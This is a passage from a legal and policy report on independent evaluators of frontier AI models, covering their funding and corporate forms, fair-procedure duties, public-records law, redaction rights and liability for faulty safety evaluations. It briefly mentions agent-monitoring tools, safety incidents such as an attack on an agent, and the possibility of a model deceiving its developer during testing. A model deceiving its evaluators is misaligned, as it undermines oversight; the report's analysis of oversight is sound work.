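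OpenAI reached a similar corporate form, but it started as a charity in 2015. Charitable assets must stay with their charitable purpose, and state attorneys general enforce that rule on the public's behalf. OpenAI later planned to remove its business from the nonprofit's control. The Center for AI Safety's *AI Safety Newsletter #53* summarises an open letter from critics, who warned that this would dismantle the safeguards the company had been founded on. Digital Watch's *OpenAI backs away from for-profit transition amid scrutiny* reports that OpenAI dropped the plan in May 2025 after talks with the attorneys general of California and Delaware.

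*OpenAI Reorganizes For Profit* reports that the restructuring OpenAI completed in October 2025 took 18 months to negotiate. According to OpenAI's *Built to benefit everyone*, the nonprofit, now called the OpenAI Foundation, controls a public benefit corporation with the same mission. Bloomberg Government's *OpenAI Is Creating a PBC. What Does That Mean?* (2025) valued the Foundation's initial stake at roughly $130 billion. That stake was about 26 per cent of the company, so the 2 per cent that shareholders needed to sue would have cost some $10 billion.

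The two attorneys general agreed not to oppose the restructuring on conditions that go well beyond Delaware's ordinary rules:

- On safety and security questions, the PBC's directors may consider only the mission and must disregard the shareholders' financial interests.
- A safety committee of the Foundation can require precautions, including a halt to the release of a model, even if OpenAI's own risk thresholds would allow it.
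- The chair of that committee sits on the Foundation's board but not on the PBC's, where the chair may only observe.
- The Foundation alone appoints the PBC's directors and can remove them.
- OpenAI must give the attorneys general advance notice of significant changes to its governance.

On paper, these terms constrain OpenAI more than Anthropic's structure constrains Anthropic, because public officials outside the company negotiated them and can act if OpenAI breaks them. Anthropic was never a charity, so no attorney general has had the same power over it. But most of the Foundation's directors may also sit on the PBC's board, in which case they would be supervising themselves. An outsider who thinks OpenAI has broken the terms can complain to the attorneys general but can't make them act.

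### How METR, Apollo Research and AVERI are organised

Evaluators must choose among the same legal forms. Two of the best-known evaluators are nonprofits, and a third has become a public benefit corporation (PBC). METR says it is a nonprofit funded by donations. Impala's *Model Evaluation and Threat Research Inc*, a third-party profile, lists it as a 501(c)(3) organisation with revenue of $13.6 million in 2025. METR takes no payment for its risk assessments, according to its *Featured Research*, and has accepted no funding from AI companies, but it uses significant amounts of free model access from them. It has also received public money through a grant from the UK's AI Security Institute and a small contract with the European AI Office.

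METR also refuses donations that employees of frontier AI companies make or direct, according to METR's *Why donate?*. Its founder, Barnes, was earlier open to gifts from individual employees if they were not senior decision-makers and supplied less than half of METR's funding, according to *ElizabethBarnes's Quick takes*.

Apollo Research used to operate under a fiscal sponsor, a charity that lends its legal status to a project. In January 2026 it announced that it was becoming a public benefit corporation (PBC), and its *About Apollo* now describes it as one. Apollo Research (2026) argued that a nonprofit would struggle to meet the growing demand for its work. It raised money from investors and bought its intellectual property from the nonprofit at a price set by an outside valuer. A charity cannot simply give such assets to a company that its former staff will own. Apollo reserved two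 board seats for "mission directors", who are independent of its funders and may put the mission first. Daniel Kokotajlo, a former OpenAI researcher, was the first. The second seat will exist only when the board grows to six.

Apollo Research asks the organisations it works for to pay a fair market price. Apollo's *Our Norms on Security, Science Communication and Conflicts of Interest* (2025) rules out fees that depend on the result, and any grants or investments from those organisations outside the evaluation contract. Staff with a financial interest in a developer may not take part in evaluating it. Apollo also sells Watcher, a tool for monitoring coding agents, and the published norms do not cover whether a developer under evaluation may buy it. That is a possible conflict of interest, because an evaluator might hesitate to offend a large customer.

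The AI Verification and Evaluation Research Institute (AVERI) is a 501(c)(3) think tank that promotes outside auditing. Its head, Miles Brundage, led the proposal for an "auditor of auditors". Brundage writes in *The Launch of AVERI* that the institute plans some pilot audits but does not mainly intend to be an auditor. AVERI had raised $7.5 million by its launch in January 2026, according to Fortune's *Former OpenAI policy chief creates nonprofit institute, calls for independent safety audits* (2026). It accepts free model access from frontier developers but no cash, according to TBPN Digest's *Miles Brundage launches AVERI, an independent AI auditing institute* (2026).

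Unlike METR, AVERI accepts donations from current non-executive employees of frontier companies. Its donors also include Fathom, which promotes independent verification organizations, and the AI Underwriting Company, an insurance business that could gain from a market for audits. Brundage says no donor provides a majority of AVERI's money. The tax exemption does not require any of these funding rules. A 501(c)(3) organisation can accept a developer's donation and keep its status, as long as it continues to serve the public.

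Each of the three arrangements has a weakness. METR depends on donors and on free access that a developer could withdraw. Apollo's paying clients and investors may let it grow faster, but they also give it more people to please. As a 501(c)(3) organisation, AVERI may not make lobbying a substantial part of its work, which limits how much it can lobby for the auditing laws it favours.

### When a state can fund an evaluator

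Many state constitutions let governments spend public money only for a public purpose. Illinois has an express rule. California bans gifts of public money, but its courts do not treat spending as a gift if it serves a public purpose. The rule restricts the government that pays and does not make the recipient a public body. Congress is similarly limited to spending for the general welfare, but federal courts almost always accept its judgement of what qualifies.

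State courts differ in how strictly they test for a public purpose. Texas courts ask whether the main purpose of a payment is public, whether the government keeps enough control over the money to ensure the purpose is achieved, and whether the public gets something in return. Arizona courts are stricter. In *Schires v. Carlat* (2021), the Arizona Supreme Court struck down the city of Peoria's promise to pay a private university and its landlord more than $2 million if the university opened a campus there. The court ruled that the expected boost to the local economy did not count as something the city had received in return.

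A state that wants to fund an AI evaluator should therefore buy something specific, such as tests of the models its own agencies use or methods that anyone may use for free. The contract could release the money in stages, give the state access to the results, and require repayment if the evaluator doesn't do the work. Paying for a vague promise to strengthen the local AI safety sector might satisfy a deferential court but would be risky in Arizona.

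A grant for testing one developer's model would be hardest to defend if only that developer received the report. The state would be paying for testing that the developer should fund, and the public would learn nothing from it.

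## Must a private evaluator be open and give a fair hearing?

A private evaluator owes nobody constitutional due process unless a court treats it as a state actor. Older judge-made rules can still require it to act fairly if it controls access to a trade. American law does much less to require openness. The evaluator can usually keep its records private, and its contract with the developer largely determines what the public learns.

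### Private bodies that control a trade

Innkeepers and carriers once had a duty to serve any traveller on reasonable terms, because a traveller turned away at night might have nowhere else to go. In *James v. Marinship* (1944), California's Supreme Court applied similar reasoning to a union that controlled the jobs at a shipyard but denied full membership to Black workers. Courts later extended the duty to professional associations, and California's judges now call the corresponding right "fair procedure".

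The leading case began in 1959, when Leon Pinsker applied to join an orthodontists' association. His state licence already let him practise, but the association set the standards for the specialty and certified those who met them. Its members heard that he shared patients with a partner who lacked the required training, which they thought broke an ethics rule. They never told him this before voting. At the final vote, in January 1961, the only new evidence came from two orthodontists whom an officer had questioned while waiting for lunch. The association rejected Pinsker without giving a reason.

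In *Pinsker v. Pacific Coast Society of Orthodontists*, Justice Tobriner (1974) held for a unanimous court that the association's decision on Pinsker's application had to be "both substantively rational and procedurally fair". The association should have told Pinsker what was wrong with his application and given him a real chance to answer. It did not have to hold anything like a trial, and a written reply might have been enough. The court ordered the association to reconsider him but did not require it to admit him. It also let the association keep its ethics rule, even though the rule demanded more training than the state did. Tobriner stressed that these requirements came from the common law, not the Constitution.

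Justice Kennard (2000), in *Potvin v. Metropolitan Life Ins. Co.*, explained how much power a private body must have before the duty applies. The insurer MetLife had dropped Louis Potvin, an obstetrician, from its list of preferred doctors because of his malpractice record. Patients had sued him four times. Three had dropped their claims, and one had settled for $713,000. His contract allowed either side to end it without cause on 30 days' notice, and MetLife refused him a hearing.

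The court held that an insurer owes fair procedure only if removal from its list would significantly impair the ability of "an ordinary, competent physician" to practise in the area. It sent the case back for evidence on whether MetLife had that power. If it did, the contract's "without cause" clause could not take away Potvin's right to fair procedure.

Three of the seven judges dissented. Justice Brown objected that an insurer could not know in advance whether its market share was large enough to trigger the duty, and that textile workers who lost their jobs got no such hearing. The same uncertainty applies to AI evaluators, since nobody has measured how much power any of them has over a developer's business.

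California has since widened the doctrine. In *Boermeester v. Carry* (Groban, 2023), the state's Supreme Court applied it to a private university that had expelled a student for violence against a former girlfriend. The university had no monopoly, but the court considered education an important "quasi-public" service and noted that an expelled student might struggle to finish a degree elsewhere. The duty to provide fair procedure depends on how a body's decisions affect people, though courts label the bodies that owe it "quasi-public". The student was entitled to notice of the charges and a meaningful chance to respond, but not to a live hearing at which he could question the witnesses.

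A private body also cannot avoid the duty simply by leaving hearings out of its rules. In a later case about a private institute, the California Court of Appeal said that the right to fair procedure does not depend solely on whether the institute's own rules provide a hearing. The law varies in other states, and many courts intervene mainly to make a private body follow its own rules.

### How closely courts check an accreditor

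Federal courts have imposed a similar duty on the private bodies that accredit colleges. The federal government relies on these bodies to decide which colleges' students can receive federal loans and grants, so losing accreditation can close a school. In *Professional Massage Training Center v. Accreditation Alliance of Career Schools & Colleges*, Judge Wilkinson (2015) held that accreditors are not state actors but must still "play it straight".

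The dispute concerned a massage school in Missouri. The accreditor inspected the school twice, put it on probation twice and accepted hundreds of pages of replies. It then voted 12–0 against renewing the school's accreditation, mainly because the school's managers kept leaving. An appeals panel agreed. The trial judge heard four days of evidence, decided that the school was adequately managed, restored its accreditation and awarded it more than $400,000.

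The Fourth Circuit reversed. It held that a court may ask only whether the accreditor acted arbitrarily and whether substantial evidence, meaning more than a scintilla, supported its decision. The accreditor could use general standards, such as requiring a "sufficient" number of managers, because it had to apply them to nearly 750 very different schools.

The school also complained of bias, pointing to emails in which the accreditor's staff expressed frustration with the school's owner. Wilkinson thought irritation was not enough, but that the risk of bias would be too high if a decision-maker had money at stake or had been personally abused by the applicant. Schools have rarely won under this standard. In the D.C. Circuit's *William Loveland Coll. v. Distance Educ. Accreditation Comm’n* (2019), for example, the college appealed after a trial judge applied the same duty and ruled against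 it.

The federal duty rests partly on the Higher Education Act, which gives accreditors their role in student aid and sends lawsuits against them to federal court. No federal statute yet gives AI evaluators a comparable role, so a developer or auditor would have to rely mainly on state law.

### A developer that fails its audit

If an auditor in Illinois reports that a developer has not followed its safety framework, the developer can still sell its models and hire a different auditor the next year, and only the Attorney General can seek a penalty. The auditor therefore probably lacks the kind of power that *Pinsker* and *Potvin* require. The developer's main protection is its contract with the auditor, which can give it time to comment on a draft report.

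That could change if insurers, large customers and government buyers all refused to deal with a developer that had no clean audit, and only two or three firms could provide one. *Potvin* weakens the argument an auditor might then make, that it had only given an opinion and others had chosen to act on it. The doctor claimed that other insurers dropped him once they learned what MetLife had done, and the court treated the wider damage to his practice as relevant evidence of MetLife's power. An auditor also could not avoid review on the ground that it had excluded nobody. In *Salkin v. California Dental* (1986), a state appeals court rejected dental associations' argument that courts could not review a penalty short of expulsion.

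If the duty applied, the auditor would have to tell the developer which findings counted against it and consider its answer before issuing the final report. The auditor could probably keep its test questions secret so that the developer could not train a model to pass them, as long as it described the failure clearly enough for the developer to respond. Brundage and colleagues recommend a similar process on practical grounds, in which companies get structured opportunities to correct factual errors but are prevented from influencing the conclusions.

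A court would be very unlikely to rerun the test itself. Judges have refused to second-guess the management of a massage school, and they have even less reason to decide whether a model was deceiving its developer. If the auditor had ignored the developer's answer, the usual remedy would be an order to reconsider, though damages are also possible. According to the law firm Nelson Hardiman (2008), a California ruling that year confirmed that medical providers can claim damages if an insurer refuses them entry to its network without fair procedure. The provider in that case was a company, so the doctrine protects companies as well as individuals.

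### An auditor that cannot get designated

An auditor's rights depend on who turns it down. An auditor that California refuses to designate under SB 813 can rely on administrative law and possibly on constitutional due process. Its claim would be stronger if the state withdrew an existing designation, because due process protects an entitlement already held much better than the hope of getting one.

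*Pinsker* would matter more if a private body chose the auditors. The standards body that Google, OpenAI and Anthropic are planning would reportedly certify outside auditors. If developers hired only auditors it certified, certification would be a practical necessity for auditors, as membership was for orthodontists in *Pinsker*. The body would then have to give a rejected auditor its reasons and a chance to answer them.

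It could still set high standards. It might refuse an auditor that subcontracted its hardest tests to unqualified people, much as the orthodontists could object to Pinsker's partner. But suppose it rejected an auditor soon after the auditor had published a damaging report on OpenAI, and an OpenAI executive had voted on the application. The auditor could argue that it was retaliating and that the executive's employer had money at stake. Nine of the 13 seats on the massage school's accreditor belonged to people who ran schools it accredited, so having industry members vote does not by itself make a decision unfair, but a member with a direct stake in the result is a more serious problem.

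Fair procedure protects the developer or auditor whose business is at risk, but it does not give the people who use a model, or who could be harmed by its failures, a right to see the evidence.

### When an evaluator's data become public records

The federal Freedom of Information Act (FOIA) generally does not cover the records of private groups that an agency funds, as *Forsham v. Harris* (1980) shows. In that case, private doctors and scientists had used about $15 million in federal grants to compare diabetes treatments over several years. They reported that a common drug seemed to increase deaths from heart disease. Other doctors doubted the finding and asked the government for the raw data on more than 1,000 patients.

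The government did not have the data, although the grant terms entitled it to them. The Supreme Court held, seven to two, that the data were not agency records because a private group had created, owned and kept them. It made no difference that the government had paid for the study, or that regulators had relied on the published results when they proposed a warning label for the drug.

A nonprofit that tests models with a federal grant would be in the same position. A journalist could request the report it sent to CAISI, but not the transcripts it kept on its own servers. Congress narrowed *Forsham* in 1998. If an agency uses published findings from grant-funded research to develop a legally binding rule, the public can now request the underlying data through the agency. The change does not cover ordinary contracts, and it excludes trade secrets. An evaluator's raw data would therefore be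 most open to public request if the evaluator worked under a grant and its published results led to a binding federal limit on AI models.

### Reports that an evaluator gives the government voluntarily

Even a report that reaches an agency can stay secret. After the Three Mile Island accident in 1979, American nuclear utilities set up the Institute of Nuclear Power Operations, a private nonprofit that inspects their plants. It investigated equipment failures and mistakes, partly through candid interviews with plant workers. It gave its reports to the Nuclear Regulatory Commission on condition that the commission would not release them without the institute's consent.

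A consumer group, the Critical Mass Energy Project, requested the reports under FOIA. The agency refused, citing the exemption for confidential commercial information. In *Critical Mass Energy Project v. NRC* (1992), the D.C. Circuit ruled 7–4 for the agency. It held that commercial information a company voluntarily gives the government is confidential if the company would not normally release it to the public. The group warned that agencies and industries could now keep safety information secret by agreeing that companies would supply it "voluntarily". The court answered that FOIA does not require an agency to compel companies to submit information in order to give the public more access.

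The nuclear institute closely resembles the standards body that AI developers are planning. If that body investigated incidents and shared its reports with CAISI in confidence, CAISI could very probably withhold the commercial details from the public. The case for secrecy is that workers and companies speak more openly when they don't expect their words to be published. But people who live near a plant or use a model then have to trust the industry and its regulator without seeing what either knows.

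Making the reports compulsory would not necessarily make them public. At the time of *Critical Mass*, companies had less protection for information they were forced to hand over than for information they volunteered. In *Food Marketing Institute v. Argus Leader Media* (2019), the Supreme Court rejected the rule that a company had to show substantial competitive harm to keep such information confidential. Commercial information is now confidential at least when its owner keeps it private and the government has promised to keep it private too. Since 2016, an agency has also had to foresee some harm from releasing a record before withholding it, though courts disagree about how much this adds for records containing business secrets.

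### States that look past the private label

Some states apply their records laws to a private body if it is the "functional equivalent" of a public agency. Connecticut's Supreme Court adopted the test in a 1980 case about Woodstock Academy, a privately run school that served as its town's public high school. The court considered four factors, none of which is decisive alone: whether the academy performed a governmental function, how much public money it received, how involved the government was in running it, and whether the government had created it.

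Tennessee adopted a similar test in *Memphis Publishing v. Cherokee Children & Family Services* (2002). The court held that the public had a right to see the records of a nonprofit that ran part of the state's subsidised childcare programme and got nearly all its income from government contracts.

An evaluator that a developer hires would fail this test almost everywhere. A nonprofit that existed only to run a state's AI testing programme, with the state's money and under its direction, might well pass it. Unlike under FOIA, the public could then request the nonprofit's own files, not only those it had sent to the state.

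Illinois law is narrower. It treats a contractor's records as public if they directly relate to a governmental function that the contractor performs for a public body. The auditors that Illinois will require from 2028 will work for developers, not the state, so this provision is unlikely to make their records public.

### When expert advice must be given in public

The Federal Advisory Committee Act of 1972 covers groups that a federal agency or the President "established or utilized" to get advice, if at least one member is not a federal employee. Such a group needs a charter and a fair balance of viewpoints. It must announce its meetings in advance, normally hold them in public and make its papers available. It can close a meeting to protect trade secrets or national security, but officials must give written reasons.

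The Supreme Court read the word "utilized" in the Federal Advisory Committee Act narrowly in *Public Citizen v. Department of Justice* (1989). A committee of the American Bar Association, a private lawyers' group, rated candidates for federal judgeships at the Justice Department's request. The Court held that the Act did not apply, although the department plainly used the committee's advice in the ordinary sense of the word. Lower courts have since asked whether the government actually manages or controls a group.

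An expert panel can fall outside the Federal Advisory Committee Act if a contractor chooses its members. In *Byrd v. EPA* (1999), the Environmental Protection Agency hired a company to assemble scientists to review a report on benzene, a toxic chemical. The agency suggested names and sent officials to the meeting, but the D.C. Circuit held that the Act did not apply because the contractor had chosen the panel. If CAISI hired a nonprofit to convene experts on testing models for biological risks, those experts could meet in private. The result would probably be different if CAISI picked the experts itself and asked them for joint recommendations.

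Joint advice matters because the Act does not cover a meeting at which officials only collect individual opinions. The signatories of the White House accord agreed a timetable with officials in December, but it covers their own steps and is not advice to the government. If the Super Intelligence Force asked the six companies to recommend national testing rules as a group, the Act could apply. The companies might then struggle to meet the requirement for balance, since all of them would be subject to the rules.

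The task force might be able to avoid the Act's requirements. Its head, Jay Clayton, is also Director of National Intelligence, and in that role he can exempt an advisory committee of his office if national security prevents it from complying. It is unclear whether that exemption could cover a group that advised a White House task force. The Act applies only to federal bodies, so California's open-meetings law would determine whether the public can attend the working groups that SB 813 requires.

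In 1997 Congress exempted committees of the National Academy of Sciences, a private body that advises the government, from most of the Federal Advisory Committee Act. The Academy must still name proposed members, let the public comment on them, open the meetings at which it gathers evidence and publish its final reports, but its experts can deliberate in private. The same rules would suit a panel on AI testing, because outsiders could check who sat on it and what evidence it heard without attending discussions of how to misuse a model.

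### Who may block or redact a report

For most private evaluations, none of these laws requires anyone to publish anything, so publication depends on the contract. Brundage and colleagues note that the terms on which developers give evaluators access are rarely public. Those that evaluators and developers have disclosed differ a good deal.

| Evaluation | What the developer can withhold | What the evaluator can still publish |
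|---|---|---|
| METR at Anthropic | Details in narrow categories | Its findings, and whether it thinks the redactions are justified |
| SecureBio at Anthropic | The whole review | Only what Anthropic approves |
| METR's inquiry into the Hugging Face attack | Non-public information | Its findings, and whether redactions removed anything important |
| Apollo Research at OpenAI | What employees say in conversation, unless Apollo can establish it independently | That OpenAI declined to confirm it |
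| Evaluations after release under the EU Code of Practice | Normally nothing after 30 business days, if the evaluator follows rules on matters such as users' data | Its results, without retaliation |

METR's October assessment of Anthropic showed that a right to redact can matter almost as much as a veto. Adan and colleagues define an independent evaluation partly by whether evaluators can communicate their findings without undue influence from the developer. They also cite research showing that dependence on industry resources can discourage researchers from publishing unwelcome findings even without censorship.

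Developers have good reasons to keep some things secret. An account of how testers got a model to help with a biological weapon could teach others to do the same, and details of a training method could help a less careful competitor. These are reasons to remove such details, but they rarely justify hiding that a model failed a test, how serious the failure was or whether the developer fixed it. Brundage and colleagues suggest publishing a summary or redacted version while giving the full report to the company's board and, in some cases, to regulators. This would work better if someone other than the developer settled disputes over redactions, as officials could under the FRONTIER Act.

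A nondisclosure agreement can also cover much more than trade secrets. Information is a trade secret only if it has economic value because it is secret and its owner takes reasonable steps to protect it, but a nondisclosure agreement can cover anything the developer marks as confidential, including facts that are merely embarrassing.

An evaluator that broke such a promise could not count on the First Amendment for protection. In *Cohen v. Cowles Media* (1991), two Minnesota newspapers had promised a political adviser anonymity and then named him. The Supreme Court held that the First Amendment did not bar his claim for damages, even though the story was true and newsworthy. A court might refuse to enforce an agreement that concealed a crime or a grave danger to the public, but an evaluator that relied on this would take a serious risk.

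Reporting in confidence to officials is sometimes safer. The Defend Trade Secrets Act of 2016 protects people, including contractors, from liability under trade secret law if they confidentially report a suspected violation of law to the government. California's SB 53 bars developers from using contracts to silence certain employees about catastrophic risks, but it probably does not cover an outside evaluator's staff.

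Neither law clearly helps an evaluator that discovers a dangerous but legal capability. An evaluator that wants the right to warn CAISI or the public about such a capability should negotiate that right before the work begins.

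## Who is answerable when a private evaluation is wrong?

An evaluator can also miss a danger. Suppose it reports that a model has adequate safeguards against use in cyberattacks, and the developer releases the model. A criminal then uses the model to break into the controls of a waterworks and contaminate the water. A woman who has never used the model or read the report drinks the water and suffers lasting injuries.

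A person harmed by a crime committed with an AI system can sue the criminal, if the police find him, and the developer. The victim can also try to sue the evaluator if it was careless. No American court has yet ruled on such a claim against an AI evaluator, but older cases about product testers suggest that it could succeed. Those cases give much less support to claims by people who lose only money.

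### What the injured woman must prove

The woman would have to show that the evaluator owed her a duty of care, that it was careless and that its carelessness caused her injury. The duty is hard to prove because the evaluator dealt only with the developer. Many courts turn to section 324A of the Restatement (Second) of Torts, an influential summary of American injury law. It applies to anyone who undertakes work for a client, paid or unpaid, and should recognise that the work is necessary to protect other people. METR would not be exempt on the grounds that it charges developers nothing.

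Under section 324A, as LexPlug's *Patton v. Simone Case Brief* sets out, the woman must also prove one of three things:

- the evaluator's carelessness increased the risk of harm;
- the evaluator had taken over a duty that the developer owed her;
- the harm happened because she or the developer relied on the evaluation.

An injured person's best argument against the evaluator is probably reliance, since she can point to the developer's reliance rather than her own. An email showing that the developer released the model because the evaluator had approved the safeguards would help her a great deal. She would have more trouble showing that the evaluator had taken over the developer's duty. Many courts require an outside party's work to replace the client's own precautions, and OpenAI, for example, describes outside tests as a supplement to its own.

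The closest case involving a testing laboratory is *Hempstead v. General Fire Extinguisher Corporation* (Steel, 1967). In 1963, Allen Hempstead was helping to put out a fire at an apartment complex in Arlington, Virginia, when an extinguisher exploded and injured him. Underwriters Laboratories had listed that type of extinguisher as meeting its standards, and the county's fire code let officials rely on such listings. The laboratory argued that it owed Hempstead nothing because it had no contract or other relationship with him.

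Judge Steel, sitting in Delaware but applying Virginia law, found no earlier decision on a testing company's liability. He relied on section 324A and held that the laboratory would be liable if Hempstead proved that it had carelessly approved the design and thereby caused his injury. The ruling only allowed the case to go to trial. It was generous to Hempstead because Steel compared the actual risk with the risk if the laboratory had been careful. Many later courts instead ask whether the defendant increased the risk compared with doing nothing. Under that stricter test, a mistaken approval increases the risk only if the developer would otherwise have delayed the release or added safeguards.

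New Jersey's Supreme Court upheld a verdict against a private standard-setter in *Snyder v. American Association of Blood Banks* (1996). The association, a nonprofit, inspected blood banks and wrote standards for them. It had declined to recommend a screening test that might have excluded donors at high risk of AIDS, and William Snyder contracted HIV from a transfusion in 1984. The jury assigned the association 30 per cent of the fault. The court held that the association's government-like role did not entitle it to immunity.

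The evaluator in the waterworks example could blame the criminal, but courts are reluctant to accept that defence when the defendant was supposed to guard against that very crime. The woman would still have to prove that the evaluator was careless, since a competent evaluator can miss a flaw. Because there are few agreed methods for testing AI, her lawyers would look for evidence that the evaluator had skipped planned tests or ignored a warning. The courts looked for similar evidence in *Schmitt*, the German breast-implant case.

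### When a seal of approval creates a duty

A second line of cases concerns what an endorser tells the public. Zayda Hanberry bought a pair of shoes that bore the seal of *Good Housekeeping* magazine and slipped in them on her vinyl kitchen floor the same day. She sued the magazine's publisher, Hearst, claiming it had tested the shoes carelessly or not at all.

Hearst replied that calling the shoes "good ones" was only an opinion. In *Hanberry v. Hearst Corp* (1969), a California appeals court rejected this defense because Hearst had presented itself as a disinterested expert and earned money from the seal. The court held that Hearst had to use ordinary care in issuing the seal. It refused to impose strict liability, which would have made Hearst pay even if it had been careful, because Hearst had at most examined samples and could not vouch for every pair.

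Unlike the woman in the example, Hanberry had relied on the seal. But section 311 of the Restatement, which Ault quoted, also covers third parties whom the speaker should expect to be in danger if someone acts on the false information. An evaluator that tells a developer its safeguards work knows that the developer may release the model on that basis.

California courts have kept the rule narrow. In *Walters v. Seventeen Magazine* (1987), the California Court of Appeal held that a magazine that had merely carried an advertisement for a harmful product owed its readers no such duty. In *Yanase v. Automobile Club of So. Cal* (1989), the same court rejected a claim over a guest shot at a motel listed in the club's guidebook, because the guidebook had made no positive statement about security. An evaluator can therefore limit its exposure by writing exactly what it tested. "We found no working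 attack in ten days" is more informative and much safer than "the safeguards are adequate".

### Why lost money is different

Suppose a bank read the same report, built its customer service on the model and lost $50 million when the safeguards failed. The bank would face the rule in *Ultramares v. Touche* (1931). In that case, accountants had certified a rubber importer's balance sheet and supplied 32 copies. The balance sheet showed a net worth of more than $1 million, but the company was insolvent. Ultramares, a finance company, relied on the certificate when it lent the importer money, and lost the money.

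Judge Cardozo, writing for New York's highest court, accepted that the accountants might have been careless but held that they owed Ultramares no duty of care. He feared that otherwise one mistake could expose accountants to liability "in an indeterminate amount for an indeterminate time to an indeterminate class". But he let the fraud claim go to a new trial, because an accountant who certifies accounts without genuinely believing they are accurate may be committing fraud.

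Many states now let a somewhat wider group sue, but only people the professional supplied the information to guide. Justia's *Leining v. Foster Poultry Farms, Inc* describes a shopper's failed claim that American Humane, a private certifier, had carelessly approved chicken as humanely raised. The law firm Severson points out that she had suffered no physical injury and so could not use the rule in *Hanberry*. The bank would have a reasonable claim if the evaluator had prepared the report for a few named customers of the developer, but probably not if the bank had downloaded it from a website.

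### The credit-rating agencies' defence

The bank's claim would also raise a free speech question. Credit-rating agencies, which grade how likely a borrower is to repay, had long argued that a rating is an opinion on a matter of public concern, much like a newspaper editorial. Some courts agreed and required investors to prove that the agency knew the rating was false or recklessly disregarded the truth.

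That defence weakened after 2008, when bonds and funds with top ratings collapsed. In *Abu Dhabi Commercial Bank v. Morgan Stanley* (2009), a federal judge in New York refused to apply it to ratings that the agencies had given to a select group of investors rather than the general public. In 2014, a California appeals court let CalPERS, the state employees' pension fund, pursue a similar claim over the $1.3 billion it had put into three investment vehicles. In the Dodd-Frank Act of 2010, Congress declared that rating agencies' work was "fundamentally commercial" and brought their liability under securities law closer to that of auditors.

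The credit rating agencies still won some cases. In 2012 the Sixth Circuit upheld the dismissal of claims by Ohio pension funds, treating the ratings as predictions. Other disputes were settled, so courts never fully resolved how much legal protection a rating has. Standard & Poor's paid $1.375 billion in 2015 to settle claims by the federal government and a group of states.

An AI evaluator's free speech defence would depend on its audience and on whether it was paid. The defence is strong for a nonprofit that publishes unpaid research for everyone, especially against claims for lost money, but weak for a company that sells a developer a favourable report to show to insurers. Neither could defend a statement it did not believe by calling it an opinion.

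### What the developer can claim

If an injured person wins damages from the developer, the developer can ask a court to make the evaluator pay a share. The contract between developer and evaluator may limit or prevent this by capping the evaluator's liability or requiring the developer to cover it. Even without such terms, a developer that withheld test results from the evaluator would have a weak claim.

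Developers have more reason to sue over the opposite mistake, a report that wrongly calls a safe model dangerous. If the report is public, *Bose v. Consumers Union* (1984) gives the evaluator considerable protection. *Consumer Reports* had written that the sound from a Bose loudspeaker seemed to wander "about the room", but the trial judge found that it moved along the wall. The Supreme Court ruled against Bose because it had not proved that the magazine knew the statement was false or recklessly disregarded the truth. The trial judge had treated Bose as a public figure, and a court would very likely treat a leading AI developer as one too.

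### What the government can claim

The government can act against a dishonest evaluator without having suffered an injury itself. In 2014 the FTC charged TRUSTe, a company that issued privacy seals to websites, with skipping more than 1,000 of the yearly reviews it had promised. TRUSTe settled for $200,000. Under the False Claims Act, an evaluator that knowingly gives a federal agency a false report to get paid can owe three times the agency's loss. An honest mistake does not create that liability. State attorneys general would likewise find it easier to act on a false claim about how an evaluator works than on a wrong result.

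The FTC's current inquiry into AI developers also involves an evaluator. Much of the reporting relies on unnamed people, whose statements should be kept separate from what the agency's spokespeople have confirmed.

| Date in 2026 | What a spokesperson confirmed | What unnamed people told reporters |
|---|---|---|
| 30 September | The FTC is investigating OpenAI, Anthropic and other AI companies over risks to consumers. It began in the summer. | The investigation includes METR, and began before OpenAI disclosed the Hugging Face attack. |
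| 14 October | The FTC sent subpoenas to Anthropic and OpenAI. | Each exceeds 50 pages and asks about safety incidents, safeguards, marketing and privacy. Demands to outside AI organisations will follow. |
| 26 October | The FTC demanded testimony from Anthropic executives and from people at other AI companies. | |

The first row draws on Constantin's *FTC probe into OpenAI and Anthropic could force executives to testify* (2026). CBS News' *FTC issues subpoenas to Anthropic and OpenAI over safety incidents* reports the spokesperson's confirmation of the subpoenas, but the details come from one person who spoke to Curi for *The FTC demanded documents from AI giants over recent safety incidents* (2026). The agency confirmed the last step to Curi for *The FTC is demanding Anthropic execs testify in expanding AI safety probe* (2026), but did not name the other companies.

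Reports differ on METR's position in the FTC investigation. *FTC probes OpenAI, Anthropic, and METR* (Capelouto and Gold, 2026) describes METR as a target alongside the two developers, OpenAI and Anthropic. According to Constantin, CBS News reported only that the FTC planned to request information from METR. Infobae's *Directivos de Anthropic van a declarar en investigación sobre la seguridad* (2026) cites a senior official who spoke to Reuters as the source for METR's inclusion, and notes that both developers had used METR to analyse incidents involving their agents. METR could therefore be a witness, a suspect or both. By 4 November the FTC had announced no legal action against either developer and no date for the testimony.

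The FTC Act's ban on deceptive practices generally covers companies that operate for their own profit or that of their members. METR is a charity, so it would have a good argument that the FTC could not charge it. But the Act lets the agency demand documents from anyone who may hold relevant evidence, even if a confidentiality agreement with a developer covers them. METR could ask the FTC to narrow a demand, and the agency would need a court order to enforce it. Developers may share less with an evaluator if they expect its notes to reach the government.

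FTC chairman Andrew Ferguson has suggested that developers should be liable for the harm if agents they instruct in a cybersecurity test hack someone, according to The News' *OpenAI, Anthropic subpoenaed by FTC over AI safety incidents and consumer harms*. The same reasoning would apply to an evaluator that ran the test itself.

### When a private body shares the government's protection

If a federal institute had done the faulty test, the woman might have had no claim. The Federal Tort Claims Act lets people sue the United States for its employees' negligence, but not for decisions that involve policy discretion. In *United States v. Varig Airlines* (1984), the plaintiffs argued that federal inspectors had carelessly certified a Boeing 707 on which a fire killed 123 people. The Supreme Court barred the claims because officials had discretion over how closely to check each design. In *Berkovitz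 v. United States* (1988), the Court let a family sue over a polio vaccine because officials had allegedly licensed it without test data that the law required.

Private bodies do not get this protection just by doing similar work. Private securities regulators have come closest. Courts generally treat FINRA as private, but it has absolute immunity when it regulates brokers under the SEC's supervision. In *Sparta Surgical v. NASD* (1998), a company could not recover damages over a decision to delist its shares, even if the decision was arbitrary. But in *Weissman v. NASD* (2007), an appeals court let an investor sue over advertisements in which Nasdaq had allegedly promoted WorldCom's shares, because advertising is a private business activity. The standards body that Google, OpenAI and Anthropic are planning could not expect such immunity, because no statute gives it a regulatory role and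 no agency supervises it.

Government contractors have more limited protection. In *Yearsley v. W. A. Ross Construction* (1940), a company had built dikes in the Missouri River for the federal government, and the work washed away almost 100 acres of a family's farm. The company was not liable because it had done what the government lawfully told it to do.

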